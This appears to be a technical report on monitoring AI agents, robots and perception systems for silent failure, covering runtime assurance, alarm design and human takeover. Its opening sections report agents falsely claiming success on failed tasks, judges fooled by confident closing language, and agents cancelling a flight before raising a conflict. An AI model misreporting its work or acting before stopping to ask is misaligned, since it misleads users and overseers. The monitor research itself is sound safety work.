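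Agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures on airline and retail tasks. Since they failed about a fifth of those tasks, roughly one conversation in ten ended with a false claim. The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model that tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

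The share was only 3% on telecom tasks. The simulated customer in those tasks can also operate the system and see whether the problem is gone, which may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because only one of the three domains worked this way and it may have differed in other respects.

He found a higher share, 76%, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents use simulated shopping, music and payment apps. This figure counts only failures where the agent explicitly reported success or failure, and only the two agent designs that ever reported failure. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are also old.

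A common safeguard is to have another language model read the record and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on the customer-service conversations, with several kinds of instruction. None had an AUROC above 0.65 for telling false successes from real ones, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence that the work was done. But deleting the closing message raised the best judge's AUROC only to 0.64, so that language can't fully explain the judges' poor performance.

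His AppWorld test of the judges is less informative. He asked them whether each task had been completed but included only failed runs, some with a false claim of success and some with an honest admission of failure. The score measured how well the judges separated those two groups. A perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5, so the best result of 0.54 doesn't show that the judges missed the failures.

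A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better on the customer-service conversations, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half its flags were right. Advani contrasts the 72% with 13% for the best judge, but the published figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's sample were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's. Flagging a tenth of the judge's sample could therefore catch at most about a fifth of its false successes. The AUROCs are a fairer comparison, and the classifier's is still higher.

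The classifier depends on the vocabulary of its training domain. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.7. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style also changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in 20% to 25% of cases.

### Tasks that call for stopping

An agent can fail by finishing a task when it should have stopped to ask. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. In one pair, the agent has to write a briefing from an approved 2024 policy document. In the version where it should stop, the year is 2024 in the file but 2025 in the official registry.

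An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, models acted correctly on 81% of the tasks that called for action but stopped correctly on only 59% of those that called for stopping. They were barely better at stopping when the task involved changing something than when it only asked for information.

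The average score was lowest for conflicting evidence (28%) and highest for missing tools (67%). An agent that lacks a tool usually finds out when it tries to act, but it can keep working when two records contradict each other.

In the tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the agents' failures to stop came after a tool had returned the decisive information. In those cases, the record of the run contained enough evidence to raise an alarm, though a monitor would still have had to recognise it. In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. A monitor that reviewed only their closing messages would have found an accurate description of the problem, but too late to prevent the cancellation.

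Timing matters less for harmless steps. The benchmark divides its 541 tools into those that look something up, those that verify something and those that change something, and only 176 are in the last group. A slow or resource-intensive check may therefore be practical if it runs only before calls to tools in that group.

The scores depend partly on what the benchmark counts as stopping. In 18% of the runs that called for stopping, the agent did not take the harmful action but gave no reason for holding back, and the researchers counted these runs as failures. The user is safe in such a case but may not know that anything is wrong. A language model generated the tasks, though human reviewers rated 94% to 98% of a sample as well designed.

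### Timing the alarm on a robot

Detection delay is easier to study in robots, because a person watching a video can often see when the gripper drops an object. KnowNo (2023), an early system, checked for ambiguity before the robot moved. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model proposed actions, conformal prediction produced a set of plausible ones, and the robot asked for human help if the set was ambiguous. This check can catch an unclear instruction, but it can't detect a cup slipping from the gripper later.

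Xu, Nguyen and colleagues developed FAIL-Detect to detect failures while a robot is still moving. It learns only from successful runs, then scores how unusual the robot's observations or planned actions are. It flags a failure when the score crosses a threshold, which changes over the course of the task because a score that is normal while the robot folds a towel may be abnormal while it reaches for one. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that, under familiar conditions, at most a chosen share of successful runs ever trigger a false alarm, however many steps they have.

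The best version for each task averaged a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so random guessing gives 50%. Choosing the best version after seeing the results makes these figures somewhat optimistic.

An older method, STAC, compares 256 sampled action plans at each step and looks for inconsistency. This took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 seconds for FAIL-Detect's main score. In simulation, STAC usually raised its alarm only after an average successful run would have finished, while FAIL-Detect's fastest scores triggered alarms before then.

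False alarms became a serious problem when conditions changed, such as when a green towel replaced the white and grey ones used in training. With thresholds set under familiar conditions, some detectors then flagged nearly every run on the real robots, including successful ones. Setting new thresholds helped, but required successful runs under the new conditions.

FAIL-Detect needs training for each task. *SAFE* (2025) is designed for robots that use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements and can attempt many tasks. A small network reads the model's internal features, much as a probe does in a language model, to detect failures, and adds less than a millisecond per step. Its two versions had average AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82 on familiar tasks in simulation, and 0.78 and 0.77 on new ones. Scores based on the probabilities of the model's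 output tokens did little better than chance on familiar tasks.

These AUROCs use the highest score from the entire run, so an alarm in the last second counts as much as an early one. *SAFE* therefore also compares detection times with the times when people judged the robot to have failed. It reports accurate detection early in the run, potentially before the failure.

But an early alarm may be unfounded. Suppose a robot works normally for 60 steps and then drops a pot. An alarm at step 20 counts as a correct detection and makes the detector look fast, even if nothing at that point suggested the robot would drop the pot. *SAFE*'s training encourages such alarms because it labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including the normal ones at the start.

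Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, criticise *SAFE* on these grounds and give examples of its alarm coming too early or too late. They went frame by frame through 500 simulated runs for each of three robot models and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task. To reduce labelling, they first train their detector on warning signs in the planned movements, such as freezing, jerking or contradicting the previous plan. People then label only the runs on which the detector is least certain. The paper reports better detection for both whole runs and single moments.

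Some delay comes from the robot's design. Two of the three models plan several movements at once and carry out five before planning again, so a detector that reads their internal features gets no new information until the next plan. One version of *SAFE* also adds up its scores over time. This probably reduces false alarms but adds delay, as persistence time does in a flight computer.

Changed conditions remain a problem for these detectors. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) reran robot tasks with extra objects in view or reworded instructions, then used the new runs to train *SAFE*'s detector and set its threshold. This improved detection in simulation and on a real robot. But with one of the two models tested on the real robot, the improved detector averaged an F1 score of 0.54, while predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73. A constant alarm would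 be useless as a trigger, but it would have scored well here because the robot failed so often.

### Checks outside the agent

Confidence, token probabilities and internal features all come from the model whose competence is in doubt. Outside checks are independent of the suspect system, like the weight calculation on flight 888T. They are based on the agent's effects, such as a new record in a database.

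Ordinary software can check some of an agent's claims against its log, without judging how convincing the closing message sounds. If the agent claims to have issued a refund but the log contains no successful refund call, the claim is false or at least unsupported. Advani concludes that high-stakes uses probably need direct checks of system state, with text classifiers used only to select cases for human review.

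An outside check needs something to observe, and it covers only what its designer thought to specify. The examples below are illustrative.

| Task | Outside check | Earliest useful moment | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a program | Run the tests | After an edit | Errors that no test covers |
| Issuing a refund | Look for the refund record | Right after the call | The customer was not entitled to a refund |
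| Changing a flight | Look for a free seat on the new flight | Before cancelling the old one | Someone else takes the seat first |
| Picking up a cup | Measure how far the gripper has closed | Right after the grasp | The robot picked up the wrong cup |

The flight check can prevent the harm because it tests a condition for acting safely. The refund check detects a missing refund only after the attempt, which is still early enough if the agent hasn't yet told the customer the money is coming. For an irreversible action such as sending an email, checking the result can't undo the mistake, so the designer has to find something to check beforehand.

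Benchmarks make outside checks look easier than they are. The customer-service benchmark stores the correct final state of the database for every task. A real airline has the database but no record of what it should contain after each conversation. The airline can confirm that it issued a refund, but someone may have to read the policy and the customer's request to decide whether the refund was right.

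Some of an agent's work can't be checked against a known answer. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of analysing data and forming hypotheses in science, which has no clear ground truth, and note that success in writing or design is partly a matter of taste. Users usually give a research agent a question because the answer isn't known. A program can check the citations in the agent's report, as it can in a legal argument, but not the choice of sources or the conclusion. For those parts, a monitor has to rely mainly on the agent's own signals, which in the web-research tests became informative only when the agent had finished.

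## Why is silent competence loss harder to flag than a hardware fault?

A monitor that must rely on an agent's own signals is at a disadvantage compared with a flight computer, which can compare one channel with another. Part of this disadvantage comes from the nature of the failure and would remain however good detectors became. The rest comes from the limits of the detectors and sensors that engineers have built so far. These two causes are easy to confuse because both lead to missed errors.

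### A copy repeats the error

Comparison monitoring relies on physical faults affecting only one channel at a time. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider this reasonable for hardware if the channels have separate housings, separate power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding. For example, a cracked solder joint in one computer does not affect the other.

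Two copies of a neural network have the same weights, so they should give the same answer to the same image. Running a pedestrian detector on two computers and comparing their outputs could therefore expose a failing memory chip. But if the network never learned to recognise a cyclist carrying a ladder, both copies would miss the cyclist and their outputs would agree. Avižienis and colleagues make the same distinction for engineered systems in general. Identical channels can tolerate physical faults, but tolerating a design fault that reliably produces the same error requires channels with separate designs.

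Using models from different developers helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because they often make the same mistakes. A second copy of the same model can still be useful if it receives different data. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that uses a second camera and flags a possible missed object when the detections in two similar images disagree. This could catch an error caused by a reflection, but it would miss an object that the network fails to recognise from any angle.

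### No part to replace

A technician can remove a suspect computer, test it on a bench and fit another. Silent competence loss offers no faulty part to replace, because the problem is a mismatch between a working model and its situation. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside its operational design domain, so the detector can fail on it and still meet its European specification. A rare European sign may be inside the domain but appear in too few training images. The network may also have failed to learn a sign because engineers chose training settings that maximised its overall score. Inspecting the car's hardware wouldn't reveal any of these problems.

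A broken aircraft sensor often stays broken, so a monitor can gather evidence for a second or more and then exclude it for the rest of the flight. An unfamiliar road sign is out of a car's view in a few seconds, and the next sign may be familiar. A self-test at start-up wouldn't help either, because running the car's detector on stored images would show only whether the computer still produced the same outputs as before.

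Hardware faults and silent competence loss can overlap. Hodge and colleagues point out that a hardware fault can itself shift the distribution of the inputs, for instance when a sensor's mounting degrades and lets the sensor vibrate more. In that case, engineers can replace the mounting, and an accelerometer on it might reveal the problem sooner than any analysis of the images.

### Faults on a list

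Safety engineers can search for hazards with a list of guidewords, asking what would happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. For a simple sensor, the list can be short. Whatever breaks inside an airspeed probe, the computer receives numbers, which can freeze, drift, jump, oscillate or stop. Engineers can inject each of these faults on a test rig and measure the monitor's coverage, the probability that it works given that a fault has occurred. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, suggest that AI may require new guidewords, such as "is a lie".

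Lists of hardware faults can also be incomplete. Avižienis and colleagues warn that the faults that occur in service may differ from those the designers assumed. The paired spikes on Qantas flight 72 were one such fault, but they were a pattern in a single number, so engineers could reproduce them once they knew what to look for.

Nobody has a comparable list for street scenes. A human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who ended up under a self-driving Cruise taxi. The taxi then dragged the person several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any test set would have included such a scene. Engineers can add fog, blur or noise to test images, but these are conditions somebody has already thought of. Even in theory, a detector trained only on familiar examples can't learn to recognise every kind of unfamiliar input without further assumptions.

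### No second measurement

The correct answer is often unavailable while a perception system is running, so engineers have to record the data and label it later. A flight computer doesn't have access to the true airspeed either, but unlike the perception system, it has a second measurement of the same quantity.

A second measurement can be hard to get, as in Ferreira and colleagues' example of an emergency braking system. A laser can measure the distance to an obstacle, and a simple rule can compare that with the braking distance. But the car should stop for a pedestrian and only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle, and the laser can't distinguish the two. Stopping for every object would make the car much less useful. A rule about raw pixel values wouldn't work either, because no pixel value means "pedestrian". The designer needs a network to recognise pedestrians and has no simple instrument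 to check its answer.

The same gap affects testing. According to Avižienis and colleagues, engineers can test hardware for physical faults against a "golden unit", a reference system that gives the expected results. For design faults, the reference is generally the specification. A network learns from examples because nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like. Labelled images therefore have to serve as the reference. Bloomfield and Rushby add that training sets are so large that another AI system often labels them, and they don't consider those labels high quality.

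Label errors can also make a detector trained to predict the network's mistakes unreliable. If the labels omit distant cyclists and the network misses them too, its output matches the labels and counts as correct, so the detector learns to predict no mistake in those scenes. The comparator in a flight computer doesn't have this problem, because it only subtracts one number from another and uses no training data.

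A detector trained on the same data as the model it monitors won't necessarily share all of the model's blind spots. Ferreira and colleagues note that two networks trained on the same images may learn different features. A detector that reconstructs images may therefore flag some that the model handles well and accept others that the model gets wrong. Engineers can measure how much the blind spots overlap, but only for failures they have already found.

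### How much testing a claim requires

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. Its chance of running for *n* hours without a failure is e^(−*λn*). If it does so, engineers can rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate for which this chance is below 0.05. The highest rate they can't rule out is

*λ* = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Supporting a limit of one failure in a billion hours requires about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 340 years to log those hours.

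Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion by calculating how long testers would wait for a single failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission, the average wait is 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

The figures for cars are less extreme but still daunting. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. Showing that a self-driving car is ten times safer would take about 3 billion miles without a fatal accident.

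Repairing each failure as it appears doesn't overcome the limit. Butler and Finelli examine a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Retraining a network on its failures is likely to bring similar diminishing returns, and it may also cause errors on inputs the network used to get right.

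Engineers avoid this problem with airliners because they don't rely on testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, with no other information, *n* hours without a failure give roughly even odds of another *n* failure-free hours. If engineers are already 95% confident that the design contains no faults, another 10*n* failure-free hours are likely after the same test. In their example, 10,000 hours of testing can justify confidence in a first year with 100,000 hours of service, and that experience then helps justify confidence in the next year.

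The prior confidence that a system has no faults comes from examining how it works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for learned components. Developers of a perception network also usually know that it makes mistakes. The runway detector was wrong on a fifth of its test images, so nobody could claim to be 95% confident that it had no faults.

The important figure for a detector is the share of the model's failures it misses. As with Tesla's detector, claiming a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence requires testing it on about 300 independent failures and catching them all, because a detector with a 1% miss rate would catch 299 in a row with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. If it misses one, the claim requires 473 failures with no other misses.

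Engineers can inject 300 faults into a hardware rig as fast as the equipment allows, but they have to find a network's failures. If the network errs on 1 input in 10,000, finding 300 failures takes about 3 million labelled inputs, and a more accurate network would require more. Missing the same lorry in 50 consecutive images counts as roughly one failure, since the images are nearly the same. The failures must also come from the situations the system will meet, so engineers can learn little about low sun from 300 failures in simulated fog.

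Adding a detector doesn't shorten the 3 billion hours of testing. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and the target is one undetected failure in a billion hours. The detector can then miss at most 1 failure in 100,000. Showing this takes about 300,000 failures, and collecting them would take 3 billion hours. The total is the same for a better or worse model, because the model's failure rate cancels out. Only producing realistic failures on demand would shorten the test, as fault injection does for hardware.

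Multiplying two systems' failure rates gives their joint failure rate only if they fail independently. Two independent programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli consider a case where the true joint rate is once in 10 million hours. Testers could then run the programs for 100 years and still have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure, which they might mistake for evidence of independence.

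### Is the problem special to learned systems?

Conventional software has much the same problem. Its design faults are also there from the start, and Butler and Finelli point out that whether it gives a wrong answer depends on the input. The same is true of a neural network.

The first Ariane 5 rocket, for example, was lost in 1996 after a value in its guidance software grew too large for the space the program had reserved for it. The software came from the slower Ariane 4. The backup unit ran the same software and failed the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby count Ariane 5 among accidents in which components often work as required, and this software had worked on the rocket it was written for.

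Statistics cannot certify very high reliability in conventional software either. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood argues that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, recommends probabilistic testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

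This objection is largely right. The main division is between physical faults and design faults, and silent competence loss belongs with the design faults. It still differs from faults in conventional code, which engineers can read and check against a specification. Ariane's software also stopped when the number overflowed, which at least gave a sign of trouble. A network performs the same multiplications on any image of the right size, so a strange image doesn't make it stop.

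Some learned systems also have physical cross-checks as good as those in an aircraft. A conventional navigation system can detect when a drone has left its permitted airspace, whatever the drone's learned controller is doing. Ferreira and colleagues describe an experiment on taxiing aircraft in which Cofer and colleagues combined four monitors, using several sensors and standard vision algorithms alongside image reconstruction. On their experimental data, the monitors stopped the network every time it would have steered the aircraft off the runway.

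That result shows how well monitoring can work on a task with a clear geometric meaning. Ferreira and colleagues consider checks against other sensors very powerful, but mainly for such tasks. For example, a laser can confirm that an object is 20 metres away, but doctors have no simple sensor for checking whether a mole is malignant.

A network also exposes far more of its workings than a failed sensor does. An angle-of-attack vane stuck at 4 degrees gives one plausible number, while a network gives probabilities and thousands of internal values. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across its path. Its radar first classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the label had changed to "other" and back to "vehicle", and it kept changing until the crash, so the car never correctly predicted her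 path.

Ferreira and colleagues describe a kind of monitor that watches for flickering labels, which might have raised an alarm seconds earlier than any check for a broken sensor. But we can't tell from a single crash how often labels flicker around harmless objects, or therefore how many false alarms such a monitor would raise. Monitors that use a network's internal values have a similar weakness. Ferreira and colleagues call these values invaluable for building monitors, but find that the best layer and method vary from one dataset to another. In an earlier benchmark by Ferreira's team, several detectors that had done well in their original papers performed unsatisfactorily.

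### Principle and engineering

| | Hardware fault | Silent competence loss | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an identical copy | A healthy copy disagrees | The copy repeats the error on the same input | Principle |
| Location | A part, which a bench test can examine | The match between model and situation | Principle |
| Test cases | Engineers can list and inject most faults | Nobody can list every situation in an open environment | Principle, unless designers restrict the environment |
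| Check on the answer | A second measurement | Often no independent measurement | Engineering for geometric tasks, closer to principle for judgements of meaning |
| Gaps in the detector | A comparator has no training data | The detector may share the model's gaps | Engineering |
| Evidence that the detector works | Injected faults | Failures that testers have to find | Engineering, if realistic failures can be produced on demand |

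The 3/*n* limit is also fundamental, but it applies to every system that engineers treat as a black box. It matters more for learned systems because engineers know less about their design and so have less to add to the test results.

If a trusted instrument could always tell whether an object was a pedestrian, a self-driving car could use it instead of its neural network. A check on the network's answer is most useful when it is easier than the task itself. Engineers can build a check that confirms something solid lies ahead, because that is easier than naming the object, but it won't reveal that the network has mistaken a pedestrian for a parked motorcycle.

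Designers can sometimes change the task instead. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on a dedicated, isolated track, where it would not need a sophisticated learned perception system. Engineers could then list most of what the bus might meet and protect the bus with conventional equipment, but it could run only on that track.

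## What should an alarm trigger, and who takes over?

When designers can't simplify a system's surroundings, they can sometimes simplify the monitor's job. The monitor can check whether a simpler controller could still bring the machine to safety from where it is now, which is easier than judging whether a network has interpreted the scene correctly.

### The Simplex architecture

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verifiable one. Engineers work out the recovery region, the set of states (positions, speeds, angles) from which the simple controller can bring the machine to safety without breaking any limit. The complex controller stays in charge while the machine is inside that region. If its next command would take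 the machine outside, a switch hands control to the simple controller.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 30²/(2 × 4), or about 112 metres, to stop. If detection and switching take half a second, the switch to the fallback has to begin about 127 metres from the obstacle. The calculation uses only distance, speed and braking power, so the result is the same whether the learned controller has failed to detect the obstacle or is about to steer around it.

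The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind, except that it takes over from a human pilot instead of a learned controller. It compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a terrain map and, at the last moment, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It works whether the pilot has passed out or is distracted, because it doesn't have to detect which.

The standards body ASTM International calls this approach runtime assurance. Its standard for the approach, F3269, covered unmanned aircraft when it was published in 2017 and was broadened to aircraft in general in 2021. The approach allows the complex function to be hard to verify by the usual methods, as long as the monitor, the switch and the recovery function are trustworthy.

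Simplex works well against collisions and loss of control, where engineers can write down the physics, but the monitor needs a reliable measurement of the state. If the distance to an obstacle comes from the same network that failed to detect it, the monitor won't react to the obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the pairing to perception instead of control.

A cautious recovery region also causes unnecessary reversions. On a dry road the fallback might brake at 8 metres per second squared and need only 71 metres to stop, including the half-second delay. A monitor that always assumes a wet road would take over up to 56 metres too early. To address this in mobile robots, the system in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) builds the region during operation to suit the current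 context and chooses among several verified fallbacks. The paper reports that the system stayed safe under injected faults and successfully shielded a controller trained by imitation.

### Tasks without a recovery region

A car can drive safely but go to the wrong place. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands that made it skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or use up its travel budget. They tested each monitor in 108 runs.

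| Monitor | Share of mission faults detected | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
| Simplex, physical safety only | 0% | 44% |
| Checks the mission's current state | 41% | 44% |
| Predicts the mission's future state | 59% | 73% |

The Simplex monitor worked as designed, but its definition of safety did not include checkpoints. More surprisingly, the monitor in the third row detected two in five faults and triggered about 30 fallback actions per run, yet the system completed no more missions with it than with no monitor. Tsai and Hariri explain that it often intervened after the mission had become hard to save. The predictive monitor did better with about 5 fallback actions per run, but it could check against a precise written mission, which a research agent or a tutor seldom has.

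A model that reads scans has no equivalent of the recovery region, because no measured quantity shows how close a diagnosis is to being wrong. Its usual fallback is a radiologist rather than a simple, verified controller. An agent that edits files is an easier case. Its designer can let it take any action that a backup could undo and require a check before any other action. This resembles Simplex because the boundary depends on whether recovery is possible, not on whether the agent is competent.

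Stopping isn't always safe on the road either, and can make things worse if the car is on a level crossing. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, argue that designers of driverless cars must decide early whether a car should continue in a degraded mode after a fault or only stop, because continuing may require different hardware.

### Setting the switch

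When the monitor has to rely on a suspicion score, the designer must decide how the score triggers the switch. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second and a monitor scores its surroundings twice a second. A harmless lorry produces a single reading of 0.7 at 0.5 seconds, with readings of 0.2 before and after. Fog begins at 3 seconds, and from then on the readings are 0.45, 0.55, 0.48, 0.62, 0.47, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.85.

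| Rule for reverting | Reverts for the lorry? | Distance into the fog before reverting | Reversions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Yes | 15 m | 4 |
| Above 0.75 | No | 90 m | 1 |
| Above 0.5 for three readings in a row | No | 105 m | 1 |
| Above 0.5, returning only below 0.3 | Yes | 15 m | 2 |
| Above 0.5, latched | Yes | Already in fallback | 1 |

A higher threshold and a persistence time, which flight computers also use, both avoid the false alarm from the lorry, but each delays the alarm in fog by at least 75 metres. The fourth rule, hysteresis, returns control to the learned controller only after the score falls well below the alarm level. This doesn't prevent the false alarm, but it stops the car from switching controllers every time the score fluctuates around 0.5.

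Rapid switching, or chattering, is a particular risk in Simplex designs. The fallback brings the machine back inside the recovery region, the monitor returns control to the learned controller, and the learned controller pushes the machine out again. Alternating between two controllers at the wrong rate can make the system unstable, even if each controller is stable alone. Jäger and colleagues note that safety filters, which correct the learned controller's commands instead of replacing the controller, also introduce chattering.

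Latching ends the chatter completely, but in the example the car can't use its learned controller after one odd lorry until a reset. A latch suits a broken sensor better than fog, because fog clears.

A graded response eases the trade-off, because a mild first step does little harm when the alarm is false. *Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) lists steps a vehicle could take before it hands over control, such as slowing down, leaving a larger gap and choosing another path. In the fog example, the car could slow gently above 0.5, with the same hysteresis, and stop only above 0.75. If it slows at 2 metres per second squared from 3.5 seconds onwards, it has slowed to 25 metres per second when the score passes 0.75 at 6 seconds. It then needs 78 metres to stop instead of 112.

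Their paper is a proposal without test results. A learned model estimates the safety margin that triggers each step, and that model can also lose competence silently, so the mild steps are only as dependable as its estimate. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) calls for learned components to report an explicit "unknown" or degraded status when the conditions they depend on no longer hold. That status would be a better trigger for a Simplex switch than a confident wrong label, provided the component can tell that the conditions have changed.

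### Ten seconds is 300 metres

If the fallback is a person, the alarm has to come early enough for that person to take over. At 30 metres per second, a 10-second handover covers 300 metres, so the alarm must come at least 300 metres before the hazard.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which let the driver look away from the road. The system issues a "transition demand" when the driver needs to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand, and slows at up to 4 metres per second squared. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres in those 10 seconds and at least another 112 metres while braking. For a foreseeable event such as the end of a motorway, the regulation requires a demand early enough for the car to stop first even if the driver does nothing, which at this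 speed is about 412 metres ahead. A map can provide that much notice, but a camera often can't.

The car waits at least ten seconds for the driver to take over, but that doesn't guarantee that the driver will be ready. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 experiments on takeovers and found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average. Many of those experiments gave drivers an urgent problem and little time, which encourages a fast reaction. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) instead let 26 drivers in a simulator take over when they felt ready, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

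| Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| 2.7 s, average takeover | 81 m |
| 10 s, wait in Regulation 157 | 300 m |
| 25.7 s, slowest unhurried takeover | 771 m |
| 35 to 40 s, until steering is steady | 1,050 to 1,200 m |

The designer has to plan for slow drivers rather than average ones. The detector also adds its own delay. In the fog example, the three-reading rule took 3.5 seconds to raise an alarm.

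When the alarm concerns competence, the suspect system is still driving during those 10 seconds, whether it or another monitor raised the alarm. This is reasonable if a motorway is about to end, because the car can handle the remaining stretch, but much less reasonable if the cameras have stopped recognising other vehicles. Regulation 157 allows an immediate minimum risk manoeuvre after a severe failure, but someone has to classify the loss of competence as severe, and even a stop within the lane requires the car to find the lane. A human can therefore be the fallback for conditions that the car detects well in advance, but for anything closer the car needs an automatic fallback that works without the suspect network.

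### When most alarms are false

People also respond less to an alarm that is usually wrong. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a computer task interrupted by alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most volunteers roughly matched their response rate to the percentage of alarms that were genuine, which psychologists call probability matching.

This can reverse the choice of threshold. Take the earlier detector for a model that errs on 1 input in 1,000. It catches 95 of every 100 errors at its sensitive setting, where under 2% of its alarms are real, and 58 at its stricter setting, where about 37% are. If an operator matches those rates exactly, and pays no more attention to real alarms than to false ones, the outcome is

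sensitive setting: 95 × 0.019 ≈ 2 errors stopped,

stricter setting: 58 × 0.37 ≈ 21 errors stopped.

The detector that misses more errors still leads to about ten times as many errors being stopped as the other detector, because people start to ignore a detector that gives too many false alarms. This argument applies only where a person has to act, since false alarms don't make an automatic fallback less likely to respond.

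Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in a hospital's intensive care units for 31 days and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the more than 12,000 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false, so nurses who silence or ignore such alarms are responding sensibly to most of them.

But false alarms don't always have this effect. Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied air traffic controllers whose computers warn them when two aircraft may come too close. Nearly half of the alerts were false, yet controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore real ones. One likely reason is that controllers can see on the radar why an alert went off and judge it within seconds. A driver who gets only a "take over" message can't do that, which is an argument for showing the reason along with the alarm. However, an out-of-distribution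 detector's score often comes with no reason that a driver could use.

### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected the inconsistent readings, disconnected the autopilot and switched to alternate law, a control mode without automatic stall protection. The fault detection was correct and fast, unlike in the cases where bad data passed as valid.

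The aircraft was still flying normally at that moment and would probably have continued to if the pilots had kept the attitude and thrust roughly unchanged. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the two co-pilots had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

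The crew had to take over at night, without warning, and their job was harder than the one the computers had been doing. All the airspeed readings were valid again after about a minute, but the change of control law had latched, so the stall protection did not come back.

The stall warning's validity check made things worse, which matters for any monitor that has one. The warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the crew never acknowledged it. The computers treated angle-of-attack data as invalid when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the aircraft was most deeply stalled. When the pilot later took the correct action and lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, while pulling back silenced it.

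More training might have helped this crew, and so might an intermediate fallback that held pitch and thrust for a minute while the pilots worked out what had happened. A better airspeed detector would not have helped them.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many asked at once that a backlog formed. A car that has asked waits until someone answers, according to a document Waymo filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

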